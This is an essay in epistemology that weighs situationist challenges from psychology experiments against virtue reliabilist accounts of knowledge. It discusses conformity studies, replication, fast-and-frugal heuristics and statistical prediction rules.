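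In 1961 Stanley Milgram published a comparison of French and Norwegian students. Twelve per cent of the Norwegians conformed on all 16 of the trials in which the group was wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the French. Forty-one per cent of the French showed strong independence, compared with 25 per cent of the Norwegians. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the early 1950s, and that culture made more difference than any other factor, including the size of the majority.

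Axtell is right that these figures don't describe a single human nature that situations affect in the same way everywhere, since people who grew up in different places respond differently to the same group. But his point does little to defend those who conform, and a virtue epistemologist who wants to credit most people with intellectual courage needs more than a quarter of them to show it consistently. It is also unclear how much the experiments show about belief. A volunteer who names the wrong line has failed to get at the truth if she has lost confidence in her eyes, but not if she simply doesn't want to look foolish.

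### What survives replication

Since Alfano first made his case, large projects have repeated many experiments from prominent psychology journals. In his 2017 chapter, he reports that fewer than half of the effects reappeared, and those that did were much smaller. He then reviews the evidence for epistemic situationism by type. Social effects such as Asch's and people's use of heuristics (quick rules of thumb for reaching a judgement) seem robust, though weaker than psychologists first thought. Effects of mood are harder to reproduce. Findings about "embodied" cognition, in which bodily states or metaphors are supposed to shape thought, almost always fail to replicate.

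Alfano concludes that his challenge about inference still stands, but that we should suspend judgement about whether people have responsibilist virtues. This is a considerable retreat, because the claim that people are open-minded only in a good mood was one of his main examples.

His survey groups findings by kind of effect, and most of those Turri lists don't fit neatly into any group. The effect of a heavy load on how steep a hill looks is at least closely related to embodied cognition, so it is weak support for a theory. If it fails to hold up, Olin and Doris lose one of their most striking cases against perception. The effect of easy reading is better supported. Psychologists regard it as well established that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before, and they attribute this to the ease of processing it. The difference between judging distances indoors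 and outdoors already fits Sosa's account, so the case against him would lose little without that finding.

### Good memory, or memory on a good day

Olin and Doris foresaw that virtue reliabilists would respond by describing abilities more narrowly, and they presented a dilemma. If a theorist describes abilities broadly, as good memory or good vision, her theory has what they call normative appeal, since people admire such abilities and want to have them, but the evidence suggests that the abilities are not reliable. If she describes them narrowly, as recognising faces when one has not just done a crossword, the evidence no longer threatens her theory, but the virtues become "thin", and success through them is hardly an achievement for which the knower deserves credit. In a summary quoted by Axtell, they call the pressures on theory building here "hydraulic", since a theory can gain empirical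 adequacy only by losing normative appeal, and vice versa.

Turri accepts the narrow description and denies that it is a drawback. Sosa had already left it to psychology in 1991 to find out which conditions an ability depends on. Turri thinks knowledge matters partly because it sets the standard for what people should assert. But most individual pieces of knowledge are dull, so a theory need not make them inspiring. This seems right about eyesight. Someone who knows where she left her keys has not done anything admirable, and a theory of knowledge should not imply that she has.

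A theorist who excludes every condition in which people fail, simply because they fail in it, repeats the mistake of judging whether the boy can multiply from 2 × 2 alone. She needs a reason other than the failure itself, such as an explanation of how crosswords interfere with seeing faces. Until psychologists have such an explanation, "recognising faces except after crosswords" describes a pattern of results and may not describe an ability.

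The dilemma also leaves out the many descriptions between "good vision" and a list of laboratory exceptions. For example, "recognising familiar faces when rested and undistracted" may be both fairly reliable and well worth having. Whether it is reliable depends on the number and size of the exceptions, which is an empirical question.

### Alfano's triad

Alfano puts his challenge in the form of three claims that cannot all be true. In its general form, most people know quite a lot, knowledge requires intellectual virtue, and most people's intellectual dispositions are too sensitive to trivial influences to be virtues. In the version about inference, the claims are:

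1. Most people know a good deal by inference.
2. Inferential knowledge is true belief that a person acquires and keeps through reliable intellectual virtues.
3. People acquire and keep most of their inferential beliefs through heuristics rather than intellectual virtues.

One such heuristic is availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may therefore overestimate the danger of flying.

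Alfano sees three ways out of the general triad: conceding to the sceptic, rejecting the virtue theory of knowledge, or refuting epistemic situationism. He holds that virtue reliabilism leads to scepticism about a great deal of inference, and he advises people to withdraw many of their claims to inferential knowledge. But he exempts perception, because he sees little reason to doubt its reliability in normal conditions. He differs here from Olin and Doris, whose examples include the perception of faces, slopes and distances. His exemption also depends on the phrase "normal conditions", which has already raised problems for Sosa and Graham.

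As stated, the three claims don't quite conflict. If a person makes a thousand inferences in a week and six hundred are heuristic, the other four hundred could still give them a good deal of knowledge. Alfano concedes that the general triad is inconsistent only on some accounts of how much people know. To make the version about inference inconsistent, he needs either a very large share of heuristic inferences or a high estimate of how much people know.

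Axtell objects to the words "rather than" in the third claim because they imply that no heuristic is a virtue. Alfano also defends this implication by arguing that virtue epistemologists who count heuristics as virtues must explain how such unreliable methods can be reliable. Axtell replies that nobody should have to call heuristics reliable or unreliable as a whole, since a heuristic can be highly reliable on the problems it suits. If he is right, the third claim is false for people who mostly meet such problems.

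### Driving in bad weather

In his reply to Olin and Doris, Sosa disputes the inference that if our abilities are fragile, we have none. He returned to his comparison with driving in a 2017 chapter. According to Doris and Amaya's (2018) review of *Epistemic Situationism*, he grants that people once overestimated both their driving and their practical wisdom. Bad weather or hectic traffic can upset a good driver, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can drive. He thinks virtue theory likewise needs "correction, not rejection".

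Doris and Amaya say that many situationists would agree. They accept that "competent driver" remains a useful description, for instance in setting insurance premiums, but doubt that a similarly reduced idea of virtue could still guide people's ethical aspirations. That is a serious doubt about courage or compassion, but it hardly applies to eyesight, which few people treat as an ideal to live up to.

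Alfano takes Sosa to assume that one state of the thinker is best for exercising her competence, and objects that different moods suit different tasks. Some research suggests that people in good moods explore ideas more freely, while people in bad moods remember more accurately and are better at testing hypotheses. Sosa could answer that exploring and remembering are different competences, each with its own best state. Alfano himself says that effects of mood are hard to reproduce, which also weakens his objection.

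The comparison with driving has a weakness that Alfano doesn't mention. A driver is competent partly because she adjusts to conditions. She slows down on ice, and on a really bad day she leaves the car at home. But if Olin and Doris are right about the evidence, people cannot adjust to many of the conditions that affect their thinking. Someone who has just finished a crossword, for example, doesn't know to be more careful about recognizing faces.

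### Help from the surroundings

Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard concede more than Sosa does, because they deny that the thinker's own ability must be the main explanation of her knowledge. On their view, which they call epistemic dependence, whether a true belief is knowledge can depend on factors beyond the thinker's cognitive agency.

In an earlier paper that Alfano quotes, Pritchard describes how such dependence works in both directions. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to a landmark can come to know it while doing very little herself, because the passer-by happens to be well informed. A careful investigator can fail to know in unfriendly surroundings, as Pritchard thinks Henry does among the façades. Someone who uses a heuristic in friendly surroundings is like the visitor. To refute this modest view, Pritchard says, situationists would have to show that, in a wide range of cases,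 people's success owes nothing significant to their abilities. None of the experiments comes close to showing that.

Alfano regards the reply as a concession and gladly accepts it, but he thinks it counts too many beliefs as knowledge. In his example, a student taking a multiple-choice test has no idea which of four answers is right, but she is allowed to ask the teacher to strike out two, and does. She had already decided that one of the remaining answers was wrong, so she believes the other, which is right. Alfano says that Pritchard must count this as knowledge because the student used some cognitive agency, and that Turri must too because she used some ability.

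The example does not seem to work against Pritchard, because he also requires that knowledge not be lucky, and the student could easily have ended up with the wrong answer. It is a harder case for Turri's abilism, which requires only that an ability do better than chance. Turri might reply that the teacher, not the student, struck out two answers, and that a random guess between the remaining two would succeed half the time anyway.

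Pritchard's view has its own problem. If friendly surroundings can account for most of a thinker's success, he has to specify which surroundings are friendly, and he can no longer do so by appealing to the thinker's abilities. He has to specify them in his theory of luck instead.

### Credit without praise

Axtell rejects the assumption that the same ability has to be both reliable and admirable. He arranges ascriptions of ability on a spectrum from narrow to broad. The narrow ones concern faculties such as sight, which explain how a person reached a particular true belief and earn her credit for it. The broad ones concern reflective virtues such as open-mindedness, which we use to judge how well someone conducts an inquiry, and for which we praise her. A person can deserve credit without praise, as when she effortlessly sees that it is raining, or praise without credit, as when she investigates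 with great care but reaches a false conclusion.

On this view, Olin and Doris are wrong to count the thinness of narrow abilities as a loss, because those abilities never needed to be inspiring. Experiments also pose less of a threat to broad ascriptions. Axtell says that when we call an inquiry open-minded, we may mean only that the person did what an open-minded person would do on this occasion, without predicting what she will do later.

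This works well as an account of how people use the words, but it protects the broad virtues from the evidence partly by setting a lower standard for having them. A committee that appoints an open-minded judge wants to know how she will handle next year's cases. For that purpose, calling her open-minded has to predict something about her decisions, so the evidence about minor influences is relevant again.

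Axtell does not want to give up such predictions, and he also has an empirical argument. Most of the studies that situationists cite observe each person only once, so they can show that situations matter on average, but not whether the same people do well repeatedly. He draws on the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, who find that people differ considerably in how willing they are to check their first intuitions. These differences are only modestly related to intelligence, and education can improve the habits involved. *When Cognition Turns Vicious* (Samuelson and Church, 2015) lists habits of mind that reduce bias, including using rules of analysis, seeking out other perspectives and being accountable for one's judgements.

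If people have such habits, they have a kind of broad ability to correct for influences that would otherwise mislead them. Heidi Grasswick defends intellectual virtues as correctives to distorting social conditions. Doris and Amaya reply with a doubt that also applies here, that a corrective virtue may be as fragile as anything it is meant to correct. They remark that academics who are epistemically trustworthy in the classroom are not always so in committee meetings.

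Some studies follow the same people across situations, though the one Alfano describes is about behaviour. Psychologists observed children at a summer camp in five kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult praised them, and measured how consistently each child behaved. On a scale where 1 would be perfect consistency, the figures ran from 0.19 for friendliness to 0.47 for verbal aggression. Alfano says that these are higher than psychologists often find, but far too low for predicting what a particular child will do. They show that children differ from one another in somewhat stable ways, as Axtell would expect, but not that anyone has a trait as dependable as virtue theorists have traditionally wanted.

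### Taking credit for unknown conditions

In their main objection, Doris and Amaya ask whether someone can claim a success as her own if she succeeded because she was in the right circumstances. She never chose those circumstances, partly because she never knew that her competence depended on them. The question is awkward for Sosa and Greco, who hold that attaining knowledge is not a matter of luck.

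If people deserved no credit for a success whenever they were ignorant of the conditions it depended on, nobody would deserve credit for anything. An archer depends on air pressure and the grip of her shoes, and she may never have thought about either. Suppose she shoots well only in dry air, doesn't know it, and hits the target on a dry day. She still seems to deserve credit for the shot, because she made it through years of training and the dry air only let the training work. She was lucky to get the chance to use her skill, as a pianist is lucky to find a piano in a hotel, but that is different from being lucky in the result.

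But the first archer cannot take credit for choosing a good day. A second archer who knew that damp air affected her shooting, and declined to shoot for money in it, would deserve credit for that as well. The first archer will eventually notice the pattern too, because she can see her misses. A person who misjudges a face after a crossword may never find out, so she can deserve credit for the faces she gets right without knowing when to trust her judgment.

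In Sosa's terms, her correct identifications are apt but not fully apt, because she cannot judge her own risk of error. So the objection does not refute his basic account of knowledge, but it suggests that full aptness is rarer than he might hope. How much rarer depends on how many such influences there are.

A critic of externalism will say that this concedes the main point, since a person who doesn't know when to trust herself seems to lack something that knowledge should provide. BonJour raised the same objection with his example of Norman. The experiments make the objection more pressing, because they suggest that ordinary people are in Norman's position with some of their own abilities. But they give no new reason to think that knowledge requires more than reliability.

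### How much of the dispute is about a word

Doris and Amaya admit that the argument could become just a dispute over who may use the word "virtue". They suspect that situationists would advise Sosa to call his view reliabilism, to avoid suggesting that he has vindicated a tradition going back to the Greeks. They add that the old problems of reliabilism, which the appeal to virtues was supposed to solve, may then return.

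Situationists and Sosa seem to disagree mostly about the word "virtue". Both sides accept that people have competences that work in some conditions and fail in others, that the range of conditions is narrower than common sense supposes, and that people nevertheless know things. The situationist can accept this because she denies only that virtue explains the knowledge. Whatever the competences are called, both sides would expect the bird-watcher and the woman with the crossword to get the same things right.

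The choice of word matters more to responsibilists. They want intellectual virtues that people can cultivate and rely on in unfamiliar situations, and whether people have such virtues is a question of fact. Axtell and Alfano disagree about the answer, but effects of mood have been hard to reproduce, so the question is more open than either of them first suggested.

Olin (2017), in *Is Every Epistemology a Virtue Epistemology?*, argues that the challenge also applies to traditional theories of justification. Foundationalists build knowledge up from basic beliefs, and coherentists look for beliefs that support one another, but she holds that both presuppose stable abilities to form and connect beliefs well. If she is right, a theory can't escape the challenge just by avoiding the word "virtue". Axtell uses a similar thought against the challenge, suggesting that if people really are so unreliable,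 Olin and Doris need to explain how anyone knows anything.

Turri observes that participants in the famous studies of bias had to find the laboratory and follow the instructions before they could show any bias, and that the psychologists had to perceive and remember the results. So the experiments cannot show that human abilities fail generally, and they are most informative when they compare one set of conditions with another.

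## Simple rules of judgement and the environments that suit them

The crossword and hallway experiments show that certain conditions affect success, but they mostly don't show why. For a few simple rules of judgement, psychologists have identified the feature of an environment that makes the rule work, measured it, and calculated how often someone who follows the rule will be right.

### The validity of a cue

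This work goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought psychology should mainly study how organisms cope with uncertain environments. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* traces the term "ecological validity" to him. He used it for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the world it indicates.

*The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains ecological validity with the example of an observer who guesses a stranger's age. She can't see age itself, so she relies on cues such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is how closely it correlates with age among the people she meets. Brunswik distinguished this from cue utilization, which is how closely her guesses follow the greyness of people's hair. An observer can rely heavily on a poor cue or overlook a good one. In a town where most older people dye their hair, grey hair is a less valid cue,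 even though her eyesight and habits haven't changed.

*Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* points out that such correlations hold only within a particular setting. Brunswik therefore wanted researchers to sample their test cases from the situations they hoped to draw conclusions about. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* gives a reason from medicine. Older people have a higher risk of some diseases, so a researcher who invents patients and varies their ages independently of their illnesses removes a connection that people normally use.

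### Picking the name you know

The recognition heuristic is perhaps the simplest rule studied in this way. Someone who has to say which of two objects is larger, and recognises only one, picks the one she recognises. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the Germans. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

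A sample of a dozen people is very weak evidence, but Ayton and Önkal had found something similar in 1997. They asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to forecast 32 English FA Cup matches. The Turkish students knew little about English football, yet 63 per cent of their forecasts were right, compared with 66 per cent for the British students. When Turkish students rated one team as familiar and the other as completely unfamiliar, they chose the familiar team in 627 of 662 cases.

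Ignorance can help because it isn't random. Newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, so people abroad are more likely to have heard of the large ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the newspaper a mediator because it connects something a person can't observe, such as a city's population, with whether she recognizes the name. This also means the rule will fail when newspapers mention places for reasons unrelated to their size. A theorist who excludes such cases has a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's score, whereas we had no such reason for excluding crosswords.

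The recognition validity, α, measures how well the rule works:

α = R / (R + W)

R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong answers that the rule would give, counting every pair in which the person recognises exactly one object. Goldstein and Gigerenzer define α for a reference class, such as the 100 largest cities in Germany. The knowledge validity, β, is how often she is right when she recognises both objects and has to use whatever else she knows. When she recognises neither, she guesses. If she recognises n of the N objects and has never heard of the other m, the share of all pairs that she can expect to get right is

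f(n) = [2nmα + m(m − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)β] / [N(N − 1)]

This is the same kind of weighted average as the bird-watcher's reliability, with kinds of pair in place of kinds of light.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer apply it to sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The middle sister has overheard the names of 50 of them at her parents' parties. For her, α is 0.8 and β is 0.6.

| Cities she recognises in the pair | Number of pairs | Success rate | Expected number right |
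|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | about 68% | 3,347.5 |

Her elder sister has studied hard and recognises all 100 cities. She can never use the rule, so she relies on her other knowledge and scores 60 per cent.

Now suppose an examiner draws up a different list of 100 cities, and the 50 that the middle sister recognises are famous for their festivals or football clubs and are no larger on average than the rest. If α falls to 0.5 and β stays at 0.6, she gets 1,250 of the 2,500 mixed pairs right, and her total falls to about 52 per cent. Her rule and her feeling that she has heard of one city and not the other are the same as before. She beats a sister who scores 60 per cent only if α is above about 0.65.

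For real learners, unlike the sisters, α and β usually change as they come to recognise more names. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore simulated a learner who met the names of 83 German cities in order of how well known they were to students in Chicago. Although the learner also picked up two useful facts about each city, it did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised only 23. When it learned nine facts about each city, the disadvantage of recognising more cities almost disappeared.

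They also tested 22 students in Chicago on pairs of large German cities. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average. This doesn't prove that they followed the rule, since someone who picks Munich may know a good deal about it. For a stronger test, the researchers rescored answers about the 30 largest cities as though the list had stopped at 29, then 28, and so on down to 2. The formula correctly predicted whether the average score would rise or fall at 26 of the 28 steps. The students' success depends on where the list ends, just as Henry's depends on where the county ends, but the researchers could predict the effect of moving the boundary.

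### One good reason

People often recognise both objects and know several things about each. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a rule for this situation called Take The Best. The person considers cues in order of validity, which is the proportion of a cue's answers that are right. She stops at the first cue that favours one object and chooses that object. If no cue favours either, she guesses.

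*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates Take The Best by using it to judge which of two American cities had more homelessness in the 1980s. The most valid of six cues was rent control, at 0.90, because cities with rent control usually had more homelessness. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the person moves on to the next cue, a low vacancy rate, which correctly favours Chicago. The rule wrongly picks New York over Chicago, because New York had rent control and Chicago did not.

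In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared Take The Best with other methods on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, rainfall, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. The main alternative was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. The researchers used part of the data to set the cue order for Take The Best and the weights for regression, then tested the methods on those cases and on new ones. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the average results for these and two simpler methods. Dawes's Rule counts the cues for and against each object, and Minimalist works like Take The Best but takes the cues in random order.

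| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Dawes's Rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the known cases but lost nine points on the new ones, while Take The Best lost only four. Todd and Gigerenzer say this is because a method with many adjustable weights also adapts to chance patterns in the cases it learned from. The new cases came from the same data sets as the old ones, so these figures don't show how either method would do if the cities changed.

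Later tests mostly support this result but set limits to it. Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tried a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another and took days to compute. On average it did better than Take The Best on new cases, though by no more than three percentage points. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that Take The Best does especially well when there are few cases to learn from, and that Nick Chater and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2003 when comparing it with other sophisticated methods, including a neural network. Someone with plenty of past cases therefore has less reason to prefer the simple rule.

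Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe mathematically where Take The Best should do well. In some environments the best weights for the cues fall so steeply that each is larger than all the later ones together, as with 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue then scores 4, which beats the 3 scored by a city with only the other two. Adding up the weights in these environments always gives the same answer as stopping at the first difference, so regression can't do better. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the city with the two lesser cues scores 4 and should win, but the rule picks the other one. Four of the 20 problems had weights this steep. The rule can also do well elsewhere, since it came out ahead on average over all 20.

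### Virtue as a matter of fit

These results suggest an answer to Alfano's claim that people rely on heuristics rather than intellectual virtues. *Cognitive bias, situationism, and virtue reliabilism* (Bland, 2018) defends an ecological conception of epistemic virtue. On this view, a way of thinking is virtuous when a person uses it in conditions where it tends to lead to the truth or to other valuable epistemic ends, so a heuristic is neither a virtue nor a vice in itself. Bland's example is a baseball player trying to reach a falling ball. She keeps her eyes on it and adjusts her running speed so that its image rises at a constant rate. This is more likely to work than solving equations, which she would probably get wrong. But someone who judges the chance of a terrorist attack by how easily examples come to mind should use statistics instead.

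Bland's account explains why it seems wrong to call the recognition heuristic reliable or unreliable without specifying a list of cities. The account can be read in two ways. It may require only that the rule match the environment, in which case the middle sister has a virtue on the first list and loses it on the examiner's list without noticing any difference. Or it may require her to be sensitive to whether the rule matches the environment. Adam Morton, whose definition Bland adopts, describes the virtues as "sensitivities to features of the environment linked to sensitivities of the person's own capacities". On the second reading, she has the virtue only if she would tend to stop using the rule when it no longer worked.

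Under the weaker requirement, people get credit for what may be luck, a worry Doris and Amaya had about abilities in general. The stronger requirement avoids this problem, but it requires a skill that people may not have.

### Heuristics outside their niche

Alfano accepts that heuristics lead to the truth in some circumstances but, as Bland reports, objects that people overwhelmingly use them in others. His evidence includes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. More than 80 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman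 attributed this error to people judging how well each statement matched the description.

Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked how many of a hundred people who fitted Linda's description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the movement. More than 90 per cent of participants then avoided the mistake. This ability therefore depends partly on how the question is worded. Bland takes the result to undermine Alfano's pessimism, but it does so only partly, because it shows that people can reason well about such problems when they involve counts but doesn't show how often people meet them in that form.

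Bland also replies that people could not see or talk to one another without reliable heuristics. When a friend walks away, her image on the retina shrinks, but the visual system treats her as staying the same size, which is nearly always correct. Listeners also quickly work out what a speaker means, with few mistakes. If these count as inferences, most human inference is very reliable. But Alfano doesn't count perception as inference, and the success of vision in ordinary surroundings is little reason to trust people's judgements about terrorism or plane crashes.

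Bland has better evidence that people can learn to reason well outside these everyday tasks. He cites a 1988 study in which two years of graduate training in psychology improved students' ability to apply statistical rules to scientific and everyday problems by 80 per cent. The training helps those who get it, but the study doesn't show that most people use heuristics mainly in situations where those heuristics work. To settle that, psychologists would need a representative sample of everyday inferences, as Brunswik recommended, rather than problems like Linda's, which they chose because people tend to get them wrong.

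### Overriding a rule that works

Someone who can't trust her own judgement might follow a tested formula, known as a statistical prediction rule. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *The Pathologies of Standard Analytic Epistemology*, argue that epistemologists should start from findings about what makes people reason better. One of their examples is a rule published by Lewis Goldberg in 1965, which uses a psychiatric patient's scores on the scales of a standard personality questionnaire to tell whether the patient is neurotic or psychotic. The user adds three of the scores, subtracts two others, and diagnoses psychosis if the result is 45 or more. The rule was right for 70 per cent of 861 patients, while the accuracy of 29 clinical judges ranged from 55 to 67 per cent.

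Bishop and Trout conclude that people ought to use the rule for first diagnoses of this kind. The rule would still fall short of the 80 per cent threshold used for the bird-watcher, so a reliabilist with that threshold would say neither the rule nor the clinicians produce justified beliefs. Bishop and Trout can accept this, because they are comparing the available methods. A clinician who must make a diagnosis today should use the best method she has, even if it doesn't produce a justified belief.

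Most clinicians would want the right to overrule the formula when it seemed not to fit a patient. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who depart from a rule when they think it doesn't fit often do worse than people who stick to it. This can easily happen. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the rule diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly, and a clinician overrules it for 20 of the 100. She is right about each of those 20 exactly when the rule is wrong.

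If the 20 patients are no harder to diagnose than the others, the rule would have been right about 14 of them. She gains 6 correct diagnoses and loses 14, so her total falls from 70 to 62. Suppose instead that she is good at spotting difficult patients, and the rule would have been right about only 12 of the 20. Her total still falls, to 66. Overruling the rule helps only if it would have been right about fewer than half of the patients she picks out. So she can correctly sense that the rule fits these patients less well and still do harm by overruling it.

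This is a serious problem for the version of the ecological account that requires sensitivity to one's environment, because a little sensitivity can be worse than none. A clinician can still have a definite reason to overrule a formula, for example if the patient could barely read the questionnaire and his scores therefore mean little. But that is different from a feeling that this patient is an exception. The argument also leaves open which rule to adopt in the first place. Goldberg's rule was 70 per cent accurate for particular patients, and a clinician with very different patients can't assume that it will do as well for them.

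### How a thinker could tell where she is

Some animals use a rule that suits their surroundings without having to judge whether it does. Wild Norway rats prefer foods that they have smelled on other rats' breath. In experiments that Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe, rats ate one food they knew in this way and one they didn't, and then became ill from an injection that caused nausea. Afterwards the rats avoided the unfamiliar food. Rats follow the rule even when the rat whose breath they smelled is sick. Natural selection seems to have matched the rule to places where rats mostly eat safe food. If someone poisoned a food that other rats were already eating, the rule would not protect a rat that smelled it on their breath.

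People can do better than this if they find out whether their answers are right. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. They got no feedback on the first 24 pairs, but learned the correct answer after each later pair. For one group, Take The Best gave the correct answer in about 90 per cent of cases, and for the other, a rule that weighed all the cues was right that often. Choices that agreed with Take The Best became more common in the first group and less common in the second, though nobody had told the participants about either rule.

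In a 2011 review, Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that people follow the recognition heuristic more closely where its validity is high than where it is low or impossible to determine. But they also report that many people consistently choose the object they recognise even when other cues point the other way. Such a person would do well on the first list of German cities and might keep using the rule on the examiner's list.

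Rieskamp and Otto's participants learned the answer immediately after every judgement, in an environment that stayed the same. Few people have these advantages. The middle sister would need similar feedback to discover that the examiner's list was unusual, since a familiar name feels just as familiar on either list. Many clinicians also learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right, which may be why, among Goldberg's judges, the thirteen experienced psychologists with doctorates were no more accurate than the sixteen students.

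## Whether the conditions can be known without empirical research

Rieskamp and Otto's participants found out which rule suited their companies only because someone told them the right answers. If people can learn where their abilities work only from evidence of this kind, a reliabilist may have to admit that most people don't know when to trust themselves. The worry can be put as an argument:

1. An ability is reliable only under certain conditions, C.
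2. Someone can understand what the ability is without knowing what C is.
3. Introspection, which means attending to one's own thoughts and feelings, doesn't reveal C either.
4. So a person can learn only by observation whether she has the ability and whether she is now in C.

The first premise is safe enough for any ability that concerns a person's surroundings. The other two are less secure.

### Light, tiredness and arithmetic

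Light is the obvious counterexample to the second premise. Anyone who knows what seeing is knows that people can't do it in the dark, and Sosa included good light in his definition without relying on psychological research. But "good light" may just mean light that is good enough for seeing. In that case, people see well in good light by definition, but the definition doesn't help anyone decide whether the light in a particular room is good. If "good light" means a certain brightness and colour, people had to find out which. For example, a shopper who buys a jacket that looks black under the shop's lamps, then sees at home that it is navy, might start checking clothes by the window before buying them. She has learned about this condition by observation, without a laboratory. Most people learn about haste and distance in the same way, but if crosswords affect how well people recognise faces,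 hardly anyone would learn this from everyday life.

Introspection reveals more about a person's own state than about her surroundings. A woman can usually tell that she is sleepy, but she can't tell from the feeling how much sleepiness affects her judgement. A man who has drunk too much may even feel unusually sharp. And Henry would never have learned about the façades by introspection. So the third premise is nearly right. People can notice some of the relevant conditions by introspection, but they can't learn how much those conditions matter that way.

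Arithmetic is a real exception to the second premise. Take the boy who multiplies by adding. His method gives the right answer for positive whole numbers a and b only when

ab = a + b, which is the same as (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1

Neither bracket can be negative, so both must equal 1, and both numbers must be 2. Anyone can work out the exact conditions under which the method succeeds in this way, without observing anything. Similarly, a proof in logic can show that a form of inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

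However, these proofs are about methods, not the people who use them. A woman who has proved that long multiplication always works may still drop a digit when she is tired, and someone has to check her answers to find out how often she does.

In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) thought that people who find it self-evident that perception is reliable are confusing self-evidence with a strong inclination to accept something without question. He held that we need reasons to believe it, such as a record of success or an argument that creatures with misleading senses would not have survived. Both depend on observation. Alston avoided listing conditions by defining the reliability of perception in terms of the situations people are typically in. But then a person has to know whether her present situation is typical, a question he mentions in a footnote and sets aside.

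The argument therefore doesn't apply to methods of arithmetic and logic, and much of the observation it requires is the everyday kind by which the shopper learned about lamps.

### Psychology and responsible belief

Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from arguments like this one, and the first is much easier to defend than the second.

If the conditions can be known only through empirical research, epistemology must draw on psychology. Naturalists such as Kornblith and Goldman, who think of knowledge as part of the natural world, welcome this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliabilism's fit with naturalism as one of its main attractions, since it is a question of fact which processes are reliable. But psychologists can't answer all of a reliabilist's questions. An experiment might show that a woman recognises only 60 per cent of familiar faces after a crossword, but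 not whether 60 per cent is enough for justification, or whether justification depends on reliability at all.

The second conclusion is that nobody can responsibly rely on an ability until researchers have established its conditions. This requires the further premise that a person may rely on an ability only if she already has good grounds for thinking that its conditions hold. Alston has a strong argument against that premise. Suppose a woman sees a tree in good conditions, but is justified in believing that there is a tree only if she is also justified in believing that such conditions mostly lead to true beliefs. Her position now consists of the good conditions and this extra belief. It would be arbitrary not to ask whether she is justified in believing that people in that position are mostly right, and then to ask the same about the position that results. The demand has to stop somewhere,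 and Alston sees no reason not to stop before requiring the first extra belief.

The further premise is more plausible for new methods than for familiar ones. A hospital should not rely on a new blood test before anyone has tried it on patients, because the test has no record and doctors can use other tests in the meantime. Eyesight has a long everyday record, and nobody has a substitute for it. What a person knows also matters. Not going to the window is careless only after the shopper has learned about shop lamps.

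Being responsible is also different from being reliable, as the demon's victim showed. Alston's more ordinary example is someone who observes things in persistently abnormal conditions and has no way of knowing it.

### The believer and the assessor

Externalists answer the original worry by saying that a person can know something without knowing that her conditions are right, as long as they are right. They reject a principle formulated by Stewart Cohen, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses under the name KR. According to KR, a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. If KR is false, the bird-watcher who correctly names a warbler at noon can know what it is, even if she has never thought about how light affects her.

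A natural reply is that this helps the believer but not anyone who has to assess her beliefs. Suppose the bird-watcher sends her log to a county recorder, who must decide which sightings to publish. With a threshold of 80 per cent, her daylight identifications are justified and those at dusk are not. But the recorder can't separate them if she didn't write down the times, or if he doesn't know that dusk makes a difference.

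Assessors might rely on the kind of mental lists that some reliabilists used to explain the usual verdict on Norman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is that people make these lists by observing how well various processes have worked. A recorder whose list includes "identifying birds by sight" will approve of the whole log. To judge it better, he needs a list that mentions conditions, and he or someone else must first have noticed their effects.

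The rejoinder is right that the recorder must know about the bird-watcher's conditions, but this doesn't bring back the endless demand that Alston rejected. The recorder doesn't also have to know that his own conditions are right, for instance that his desk lamp is bright enough for him to read her handwriting. If an externalist is right that the bird-watcher can have knowledge without knowing that her conditions are right, the same holds for the recorder.

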